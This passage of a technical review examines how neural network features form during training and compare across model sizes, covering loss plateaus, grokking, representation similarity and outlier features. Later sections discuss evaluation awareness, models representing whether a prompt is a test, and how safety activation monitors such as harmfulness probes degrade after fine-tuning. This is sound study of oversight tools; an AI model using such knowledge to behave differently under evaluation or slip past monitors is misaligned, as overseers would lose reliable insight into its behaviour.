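| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
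| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |

The carry mattered in every test, but the digit of the first number made almost no difference in two of its four tests. Evidently, a probe can find a feature early in training that the finished model doesn't need, at least in the direction the probe uses.

The ablations also don't show whether finished models still use the representation that formed in the slow phase. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the addition models had already mastered the task before ablation, with a loss below one billionth, so the results show only that finished models use the carry. Probes for many quiet features got worse again after the drop, though they stayed better than the baseline. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to other representations, which would resemble the changes in Pythia's circuits after behaviour had settled.

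They propose that the loss stays flat because these tasks are all-or-nothing, as in the three-bit example. The 2025 version adds that features did not always form in the order the algorithm needs them, and some formed at the same time as features they depend on.

### Attention as the missing part

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) went further and intervened on the parts during training. They trained a one-layer transformer to take 16 numbers, copy the first, and then give the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17.

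Within about 50 steps, the model's outputs became repetitive, and about 80% of output tokens were the same as the token that followed. The hidden states at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse.

From about step 50 to step 150, the loss barely fell. The model had already learned to copy the first number, but it got most of the sums wrong. Meanwhile, the share of its attention on the correct input positions rose, and the repetition and the collapse began to ease. The loss dropped sharply afterwards.

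When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, the model learned the task sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked at only about 0.6. When they multiplied that attention by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau and the collapse lasted much longer.

Gopalani and Hu also transplanted parts from a finished model and trained the rest from scratch. The new model learned quickly, without a significant plateau, when they transplanted the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens and their positions). The plateau remained when they transplanted the neuron layer, or the embeddings and output layer. In terms of the product, attention was the factor that held back the others. This is better evidence than timing alone, though they leave open why attention takes so long to learn.

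They found representation collapse in language models too. In four sizes of Pythia, the average similarity between the hidden states for generated tokens rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results fit the early collapse that RankMe detects. But a language model's loss is falling quickly at this stage, so collapse can occur without a plateau in the overall loss.

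### Grokking and memorised answers

In grokking, memorised answers can hide a circuit that already works. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The network soon got every training pair right, but it generalised to the other pairs only after around 10,000 epochs.

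Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm. It converts each number into an angle and adds the angles, like hours on a clock. It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. With a single *w*, the correct answer scores 1, but some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five values of *w*, called key frequencies. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

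They used this knowledge to define two internal measures:

- The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the output, so it falls as the general circuit gets better.
- The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and uses the training pairs, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the general circuit instead of memorisation.

The network memorised the training data up to epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss then dropped suddenly in a "cleanup" phase between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the general circuit had already formed and weight decay was removing the memorised solution.

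Suppose that, on a new pair, the general circuit adds 4 to the correct answer's logit and the memorised solution adds 5 to a wrong answer's. The network gets the pair wrong until the memorised solution adds less than 4, even if the general circuit never changes. The output then jumps to the correct answer because the memorised solution has weakened, and no new part has to form.

The circuit formed gradually only in comparison with the jump in the output. Formation took 20% of the run, while the whole cleanup phase took 11.5%. On a logarithmic axis starting at epoch 1, these shares are 18% and 3.8%. The restricted loss curve also bent when the test loss began to drop, so even this internal measure was not completely smooth.

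Both measures depend on the finished network's key frequencies, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) avoided this dependence on a known algorithm. They measured each network's representation and readout separately. One measure was the smallest number of random directions needed to keep the classes linearly separable at least half the time. On modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the representation improved gradually before the jump in test accuracy, while the readout overfit the training examples.

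The same measures gave a different explanation for an earlier report of grokking on handwritten digits, where an unusual training set-up had made the representation worse early on and left the readout poorly matched to it. A delayed jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a feature was growing steadily beforehand.

### Polar updates

The optimiser can also keep the loss high while features improve. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) trained "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network that depends on only a few directions in its input. In one set of experiments, the input had 100 dimensions and the teacher used 4 to 20 of them.

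Kumar used polar updates, which set all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's gradient to 1. A singular value is the gradient's strength along one of its independent directions. For a gradient of given rank, every step has the same length, however small the gradient is, so the limit on how far weights can move under gradient flow doesn't apply.

Suppose the loss is *a*² + 0.001*b*² and every step has length 0.3. The weight *a* can't settle at zero and may end up jumping between 0.15 and −0.15, which adds 0.0225 to the loss. If *b* starts at 1, its term adds only 0.001 to the loss, and *b* shrinks by about 0.2% per step. After 500 steps, *b* has fallen to 0.37, but the loss has fallen by less than 4%.

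To measure learning without the loss, Kumar calculated which input directions the student's output was most sensitive to. If ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each input number at example *x*ᵢ, the average gradient outer product is

*G* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ.

For a teacher that uses *r* directions, Kumar took the *r* leading eigenvectors of *G*, which span the directions to which the student is most sensitive. He then found the angles θ between this space and the teacher's. The alignment is the average of cos²θ. It is 1 if the student is most sensitive to exactly the relevant directions and 0 if all of its leading directions are perpendicular to them. With one relevant direction, the alignment rises from 0.25 to 0.75 when the student's leading direction turns from 60 degrees away to 30. A stricter version uses only the largest angle.

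Kumar tested 33 teacher configurations. The loss alternated up and down for thousands of steps, and in three examples its average over neighbouring steps stayed nearly constant or rose while the alignment grew. In 29 of the 33 configurations, the stricter alignment was still rising in the second half of training. In three of them, all with at least 16 relevant directions, it ended below 0.2, so those students never properly learned the weakest direction.

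In deeper students, the loss stayed nearly flat when later layers couldn't adapt to the improving features. Kumar froze every layer after the first at step 500 in 48 runs of an eight-layer network. Between steps 700 and 1,500, the typical loss fell by 3.0%, compared with 9.7% when the later layers kept training. The stricter alignment measure rose by about 0.12 in both cases.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) combined polar updates with weight decay in a network that learned addition modulo 31. In all 20 runs, the network got every training pair right from step 4,500 to step 12,000, a window fixed in advance. The training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. A readout refitted on the training pairs reached 90% accuracy on new pairs at step 6,500, at least 3,000 steps before the network's own readout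 did. The loss can stay flat because, once every training answer is right, cross-entropy measures only how confident the network is in those answers.

These settings are far from language-model training. Kumar used synthetic inputs, squared error, a fixed output layer and all the training examples at every step. Muon, an optimiser that engineers use in practice, only approximates the polar update and adds momentum. In the deep students, both changes disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving alignment. In a small transformer trained on synthetic data, alignment rose by only 0.009 on average during the plateau, and two of ten runs met Kumar's criteria. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found large internal changes in a one-block transformer as its training loss rose, but only after they added an adjustable output scale that shrank slowly during training. Without this scale, the training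 loss fell by 7% to 10% while accuracy on new pairs improved.

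## Do features stay the same as models get larger?

Models of different sizes aren't connected by a series of small steps, as checkpoints from one training run are. Their activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers have to fit a map between two models before they can match a direction in one to a direction in the other.

The claim that features stay the same across sizes can therefore mean two things. It can mean that a fitted map, such as a linear transformation or a pairing of dictionary entries, matches the small model's features to the large model's. Or it can mean that a measurement, such as a probe's accuracy, follows a steady trend as size increases. Neither implies the other. For example, a probe's accuracy could rise steadily with size even if every model represented the probed information differently.

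Either claim also needs a baseline, because two models of the same size with different random seeds don't have exactly the same features. If two 1-billion-parameter models share 60% of their features, a 60% overlap between a 1-billion and a 7-billion model isn't evidence that size affects which features a model learns.

### Networks that differ only in width

The best evidence for continuity comes from networks trained to test it. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) varied only the width (the number of neurons or channels per layer). They set the starting weights and learning rates by a rule called µP, which keeps features changing during training at any width. Their main experiments, on both image classifiers and transformers, compared networks of different widths at the same training step, on data the networks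 had not seen before.

Early in training, wide networks had almost the same loss and gave almost the same logit to the correct answer on individual test examples. Internally, their attention patterns, the spread of inputs to their neurons, and the table of dot products between activation patterns also approached a common form as width increased.

Theory predicts this, because in a very wide network of this kind, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, and the dot products are averages over those neurons. The variance of such an average is inversely proportional to width, so a network four times as wide has half the typical random deviation. Individual neurons still don't correspond from one network to the next, and the features can differ by a rotation.

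The width needed for agreement depends on the task. About 128 channels were enough for a full pass through 5 million small images, but a pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles required a transformer width of about 4,000. On harder tasks, the narrower networks gradually fell behind, and wider networks agreed for longer. Averaging the predictions of many narrow networks removed the randomness caused by their seeds, but the average still did worse than one wide network. Narrow networks therefore learn something different from wide ones, as well as being noisier.

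Commercial model families also differ in depth, data and learning rate, and many don't use µP. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the standard way of setting up weights is still dominant. In that set-up, an infinitely wide network trained with small enough steps doesn't learn features. Real networks do learn features, plausibly because they have finite width and take larger steps. Vyas and colleagues found that small networks with the standard set-up had inconsistent loss curves across widths, so their µP result may not carry over to most language models.

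### When larger models look alike by chance

Many researchers have gone further and proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models become more alike as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The evidence was that similarity scores rise with model size. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some scores rise with size even for unrelated representations.

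One cause is width. Suppose two representations are unrelated, and the activations in each vary equally in all *d* directions. With 1,000 test inputs, the ordinary version of linear CKA is roughly *d*/(1,000 + *d*), which gives 0.09 for 100 dimensions, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.80 for 4,000. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with width.

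The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the best match between the deeper models is higher by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded between the two models, recalculated the reported score each time, and rescaled the real score so that chance level became zero. When they applied this to comparisons between vision and language models, the upward trend in CKA and similar scores largely disappeared. A trend remained in the proportion of an input's nearest neighbours that two models shared. Chance level for that measure depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, it is 1% at any width.

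Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local relationships. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that CKA compares distances, while neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are close. The paper introduced a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, it found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also generally grew with model capacity after the correction. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the scores fell and the trend flattened. On this evidence, as models get larger, their representations become more alike in which inputs are related, but much less so in how far apart those inputs are.

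Language models also agree less on the distances between similar inputs. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' distances between every pair of inputs. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only 0.10 over each sentence's closest neighbours. Some of this drop is expected, because the distances between close neighbours vary little, so the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more. In a separate test, lists of made-up words still gave a correlation of 0.31, so a good part of the agreement doesn't depend on shared concepts. The 16 models also differ in family and training objective, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

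### Pairing features between two sizes of Gemma

General similarity scores don't show whether particular features recur. Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits for simple tasks in Pythia models of different sizes, but they chose those tasks in advance. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare whole dictionaries of features from Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It paired features that were active on the same text, then measured how well the paired sets matched.

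Middle layers matched best. The highest score was 0.73 on SVCCA, a form of CCA that first discards the weakest directions, while randomly paired features scored below 0.04. The best score on RSA was only 0.22. Stretching a feature space changes the distances that RSA compares but has little effect on SVCCA scores, so the gap could arise if the two models had related features in differently proportioned spaces.

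Son and colleagues also compared groups of words. Words for nature and people scored 0.63, a good match, while words for countries and people scored 0.03. The researchers suggest that the second combination is unnatural for the models, but the choice of layers could also explain the difference. The first score comes from comparing layer 10 with layer 10, and the second from comparing layer 10 with layer 19.

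Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, and a comparison between two separately trained models of the same size would be a better baseline for judging the effect of size. Google also trained both of these Gemma models to imitate a larger model's output probabilities, which may have made them more alike than independently trained models would be. The same problem affects a result in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026). Among 15 pairs of models, the arrangement of emotion concepts was most similar in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.919. But Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and training the result on outputs from larger Llama models, so the two were not trained independently.

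Matching features between a small model and a larger one can also fail because the larger model divides a concept more finely. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) measured how much more similar Gemma's representations of paraphrases were than those of unrelated sentences. This gap widened with model size, and at 27 billion parameters it was between 0.28 and 0.29 for English and for Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The representations of paraphrases also became slightly less similar to each other, which the paper attributes to finer features that pick up small differences in wording. If that is right, the gap widens steadily while one feature in a small model corresponds to several in a large one.

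### Structure that large networks don't share

Some large networks have internal structure that even a retrained copy lacks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained image classifiers of many widths and depths and used CKA to compare their layers. In the larger networks, many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation, a pattern they called block structure. The block structure arose because a single direction held most of the variance and stayed almost unchanged across those layers. When they removed that direction, the block structure nearly vanished.

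Large networks trained from different seeds all had a block, but the representations inside it differed greatly between networks. Outside the block, layers at the same relative depth had similar representations across seeds, widths and depths.

CKA gives far more weight to directions with high variance, so the score inside the block can be low even when most of the features there are the same. Suppose two networks share ten independent signals with a variance of 1, and each also has one signal with a variance of 100 that the other lacks. Linear CKA is then 10/(100² + 10), or about 0.001, even though ten of the eleven signals in each network are shared.

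The block depends on a network's capacity relative to its training data, not just its size. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the amount of training data, narrower networks developed the block too. This helps explain why their results differ from those of Vyas and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues made 300 passes through the same small image sets. Vyas and colleagues found close agreement across widths with fresh data, and larger gaps when they repeated a set of 200,000 images. Language models mostly train on fresh text, which is closer to the case where widths agree.

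Wide and deep classifiers also made different mistakes, even when their overall accuracy was almost equal. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their accuracy differed by a statistically significant but usually small amount in 419 classes. Wide networks were slightly better at recognizing scenes, and deep ones at recognizing consumer goods.

### Reasoning in two sizes of Llama

Anderson (2026) makes the boldest claim of a change with size in language models, in *The Geometry of Thought*. Anderson had Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B reason step by step about law, mathematics, science and code, and recorded their last-layer activations. One measure was the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 95% of the variance between problems just before the model starts its answer. For law, this number fell by 45%, from 501 in the 8B model to 274 in the 70B model, which Anderson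 calls a phase transition. The number barely changed for mathematics and science.

Anderson also counted the directions within each single answer. The ratio of the first count to the second is meant to show how tangled the representation is. Dividing the first count by the published ratio recovers the second:

| Subject | Directions between problems, 8B → 70B | Ratio, 8B → 70B | Implied directions within an answer, 8B → 70B |
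|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 → 274 | 9.82 → 0.98 | 51 → 280 |
| Mathematics | 501 → 501 | 9.82 → 9.82 | 51 → 51 |
| Science | 237 → 235 | 4.65 → 1.03 | 51 → 228 |
| Code | 115 → 92 | 1.12 → 1.10 | 103 → 84 |

The values 501 and 51 recur suspiciously often. They may come from a program that keeps at most 500 directions and reports 501 whenever more are needed, or 51 when the limit is 50. If this happened, the mathematics result shows only that both models need more than 500 directions, and the two could differ a lot. The number for law would still have fallen, perhaps by more than 45%.

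The tenfold drop in the ratio for law is much less certain. Most of it comes from the count within an answer, which rises from 51 to about 280. A limit of 50 can't have applied to the larger model's count, so part of the drop may come from a difference in how Anderson ran the calculation. Elsewhere in the paper, Anderson gives the smaller model's ratio for law as about 1.1.

Another measure, which doesn't depend on these limits, is how consistently the activations move in the same direction between the start and end of an answer. A score of 1 means that they move in the same direction for every answer. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.94 for law, by 0.15 for science and by 0.18 for code, but it didn't rise for mathematics, where it was already about 0.95. So the representations in science did change, although Anderson describes that subject as unaffected by scale.

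None of this shows a sudden change. The 70B model is 3.1 doublings larger than the 8B model, so a steady fall of about 18% per doubling would also take the number for law from 501 to 274. Anderson acknowledges that comparing two sizes can't distinguish a jump from a smooth decline. The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of using different Llama versions.

### Evaluation awareness in Qwen and Gemma

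More sizes make it possible to test for a trend. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) studies whether models represent the difference between a test and real use. Earlier work had claimed that this ability grows as a power of model size, but it included only one or two sizes from most families.

Manek used 203 pairs of prompts with answers that label the situation as a test or as real use. At each layer, Manek computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations for the two labels, then projected 400 other prompts onto it, half of them tests. A layer's score is the probability that a random prompt of one kind projects higher than a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Manek recorded the best layer's score for each model, and also asked the model directly whether a prompt was a test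 or real use.

| Model | Best probe score | Position of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
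| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

Manek gives no error bars, but with 200 prompts of each kind, a standard formula gives each score a standard error of about 0.025. The difference between the scores of the 14B and 32B Qwen models could therefore easily be due to chance. The difference between 3B and 7B is about three times its standard error. If all six Qwen models had the same true score, independent errors would produce a spread this wide about 1% of the time, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain all of the variation.

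That calculation leaves out other sources of noise. Manek used one training run per size and one set of 203 pairs to find the directions, and a second 7B model might have scored 0.75. Gröger and colleagues showed that taking the best of many layers also raises the scores, especially in deep models. The scores are evidence against a smooth rise with size, but they don't establish that size caused the dip at 7B.

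In Gemma, the score falls by 0.17 from the smallest model to the largest, much more than this kind of noise would explain. But Google trained the two smaller models to imitate another model and trained the 27B model in the ordinary way, so the difference may not come from size.

Manek puts more emphasis on the best layer, which moves from the end of the network to the beginning in the larger Qwen models. The best layer can jump even when the scores change gradually. Suppose the probe works well in two regions, a late one that always scores 0.74 and an early one that improves steadily from 0.70 to 0.78 as models get larger. The best layer stays late until the early region passes 0.74, then switches to the early region. Checking whether this happened would require the scores for every layer, not just the position of the best one.

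The early peak also raises doubts about what the probe detects. The 14B model has 48 layers, so a position of 0.021 is the first layer by Manek's definition. Manek measured the activations that enter each layer, and those entering the first are the stored vectors for individual tokens. An average over them depends only on which tokens a prompt contains. The direction comes from the vectors of the answer tokens, such as "A" and "B", which carry no information about the prompts at that stage. A score of 0.754 there probably reflects differences in vocabulary between the two halves of the test. Manek cautiously suggests that the early peaks may mean larger models encode the context more abstractly, and notes that probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect.

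### Outlier features and the choice of axis

The best-known jump across model sizes is the spread of outlier features, which have very large values. *LLM.int8()* reports that setting them to zero worsened perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random dimensions worsened it by about 0.1%. Outliers also make it harder to save memory by rounding activations to 256 levels, because a few huge values force the levels so far apart that most ordinary values round to zero.

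The study counted a dimension as an outlier if its values reached a size of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the text positions. It covered ten models from three developers:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Median size of outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 7 |
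| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 21 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 58 |

The number of outlier dimensions also shifts suddenly with model size but smoothly with perplexity. It never falls as perplexity improves, but when models are ordered by size, it drops from 4 in the 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model to 2 in the slightly larger GPT-2.

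The share of affected layers, by contrast, rises steeply whether plotted against perplexity or model size. It goes from 62% to 100%, half of its total increase, as perplexity falls from 13.8 to 13.3. On a logarithmic scale, that step covers 3.7% of the perplexity range and 2.3% of the model-size range. The smooth curve in the published plot is a line that the researchers fitted through the points. A threshold alone wouldn't explain the jump, because the median size of the outliers more than doubles over the same step.

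However, the models on either side of the step also come from different developers. EleutherAI built GPT-J and Meta built the Fairseq models, using different software and somewhat different architectures. Among the Fairseq models alone, the share rises from 52% at 2.7 billion parameters to 100% at 6.7 billion, so the change could have happened anywhere within those 1.3 doublings of size, quickly or slowly. With only one model at each size, it is also impossible to tell how much a different seed would have moved it.

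Later work suggests that outliers depend on how engineers train and build a model. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports the kurtosis of activations in GPT-2 models trained with different optimisers. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are extreme. It was about 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp and 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. The study also ruled out two other possible causes, the bias terms in the neuron layers and the separate scaling of each dimension during normalisation.

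Adam is a plausible cause because it rescales gradients in a way that treats individual dimensions differently from other directions. But the model trained with plain gradient descent also had the worst perplexity. Outliers become more common as perplexity improves, so that model could have lacked them partly because it had learned less.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) shows that models trained with Adam can avoid huge activations. It argues that transformers use outliers to rescale their other activations during normalisation. When the researchers built another way of rescaling into the architecture, models trained with Adam and a standard recipe had much smaller activations. The paper also lists stronger weight decay and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, as ways to suppress outliers. The shift near 6.7 billion parameters therefore applies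 to a particular group of models, and a model of that size with a different design or training recipe may not have it.

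## Do interpretability tools keep working as a model trains or grows?

Researchers often fit a tool to one version of a model and use it on another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on the base version of GPT-4o, then applied it to conversations with post-trained versions. Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If it reorganises the model's features, a tool fitted beforehand can fail with no visible sign in the model's outputs.

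### Gone, moved or unused

A probe for harmful requests may stop being useful at a later checkpoint because the model no longer represents harmfulness, or because it represents harmfulness along a different direction, as in the rotating-signal example. The probe may also stay accurate while the model's behaviour no longer depends on what the probe detects. This failure is the easiest to miss because checking the probe's accuracy doesn't reveal it.

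To find out which has happened, researchers can test the old probe unchanged on the later checkpoint, fit and test a new probe there, and then ablate the new probe's direction. To show that the model uses that direction, the ablation must change behaviour more than ablating random directions does.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Ablation changes behaviour | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
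| Works | Works | Yes | The tool still works |
| Fails | Works | Yes | The feature has moved |
| Fails | Fails | No direction to test | The feature is gone |
| Works | Works | No | The feature is readable but unused |
| Fails | Works | No | The feature has moved and is unused |

These diagnoses can be wrong. A linear probe can fail on information the model now stores nonlinearly, and an ablation can have no effect because the model has a second copy elsewhere. The same test applies to sets of neurons, such as the old carriers in OpenCoder that lost much of their effect.

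*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found clear cases of information that probes could read from a model but the model did not use. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Linear probes identified the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes again did well, but the models' answers were poor and on average got worse with post-training.

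Laubrock also added 2,000 labelled authorship examples to a model's fine-tuning data. This changed the model's answers considerably but barely changed what probes could read from the text itself, so anyone monitoring only those probes would have missed the change in its answers.

A refitted probe's accuracy also depends on its training data. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B a list that paired names with tasks, then asked for one name's task. In one test of the final checkpoint, a probe identified the right task in 95% of the cases that the model got wrong, compared with 17% for guessing among the six listed tasks. In another test, a probe trained on only 20 examples per task and tested on differently worded prompts identified the right task in 14% of the cases that the model got wrong.

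### Probes after fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the most systematic test of frozen probes. Duan fitted linear probes for four safety-related properties to two chat models, then retested the probes, without retraining them, after twelve kinds of update to the models. Some updates were quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, and the others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights.

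Duan scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The score fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, depending on the method, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, and the median refitted probe recovered 98% of the lost score, so most of these features had moved rather than disappeared. The 2,520 cases come from only two models and reuse the same data across layers, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

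Refitting sometimes recovers less. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo 3 7B through reinforcement learning on code. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Refitting the probe raised its accuracy to 79.2%, which recovered about half of the loss. They caution that this comparison can't cleanly separate rotation from lost information.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat version of each and to a version trained on another model's reasoning. The probes worked about as well on the new versions, with AUROC changing by only −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

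A simple calculation shows why a turn of this size does little damage. If the two classes form equal round clouds of points, a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a turn by an angle θ. At 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.87. At 60 degrees it keeps half, and the AUROC falls to 0.74. The probes that Tsatsos moved to the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The angle did not predict how well a probe would transfer, so Tsatsos recommends measuring transfer directly.

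The two studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. Duan's XSTest probe was the most stable of the four, with a large drop in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a probe that detects private information. Tsatsos also chose the layers where the classes were easiest to separate, while Duan tested six fixed layers.

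A probe can fail in practice even when its AUROC is stable, because AUROC measures only how the probe ranks examples. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests from a second dataset when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the reasoning models. In Duan's tests, the median AUROC for harmfulness fell by only 0.024, but with the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the share of harmful requests detected fell by almost 9 percentage points. A probe that triggers warnings therefore needs retesting at the threshold in use.

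If a feature has only moved, its probe may be repairable without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This recovered at least half of the lost score in all 111 cases that needed repair. That is a lenient standard, but the probes for harmfulness and private information recovered almost completely. The method requires keeping the old model, or at least its activations on a fixed set of prompts.

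### Probes during pretraining

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe fitted early in pretraining still works at the end. Given a question, their probes predict how likely the model is to answer it correctly in one attempt. The questions came from six benchmarks covering mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge.

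The paper compares two probe designs. A submodel probe is a small transformer that takes in the main model's activations from many layers. A LoRA probe adds small trained adjustments to the main model's weights.

| Model and probe | Fitted at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, submodel | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRA | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
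| Apertus-8B, submodel | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |

A submodel probe fitted to OLMo 3 at step 1,400,000 scored 0.778 on the final checkpoint, and using the much older probe lowered the score by only 0.027. Liu and colleagues suggest that the LoRA probe deteriorated because its adjustments were fitted to particular weights, whereas activations change more smoothly.

This success is little evidence about whether probes for a single concept keep working. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so a probe can rank questions well by recognising difficult ones, even if the model's features have changed a lot. In a test that supports this interpretation, Liu and colleagues added noise to the weights of the checkpoint at step 800,000, which lowered the model's average score from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe still ranked questions almost as well as before, with its AUROC falling from 0.789 to 0.760, but it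 greatly underestimated the drop in the average score, predicting a fall from 51.6% to only 45.6%.

A submodel probe can also combine evidence from many layers, while a typical concept probe depends on one direction in one layer. Ordinary linear probes averaged only 0.58 on this task to begin with, so the experiment can't show whether a good linear probe would have kept working.

Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, give more direct evidence about single concepts. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors for character traits such as impoliteness, taken from early checkpoints of Apertus-8B, generally still worked on its chat version, but "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect. Tools from late checkpoints can also fail on earlier ones. For example, the dictionary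 from Pythia's final checkpoint could not reconstruct activations from early ones.

### Moving tools to a larger model

Moving a tool to a model of a different size requires a fitted map between the two models' activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a linear map plus a constant. They fitted one map from the small model's activations to the large model's and another in the reverse direction, with a penalty for any change in activations that were mapped to the other model and back. The model pairs were Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

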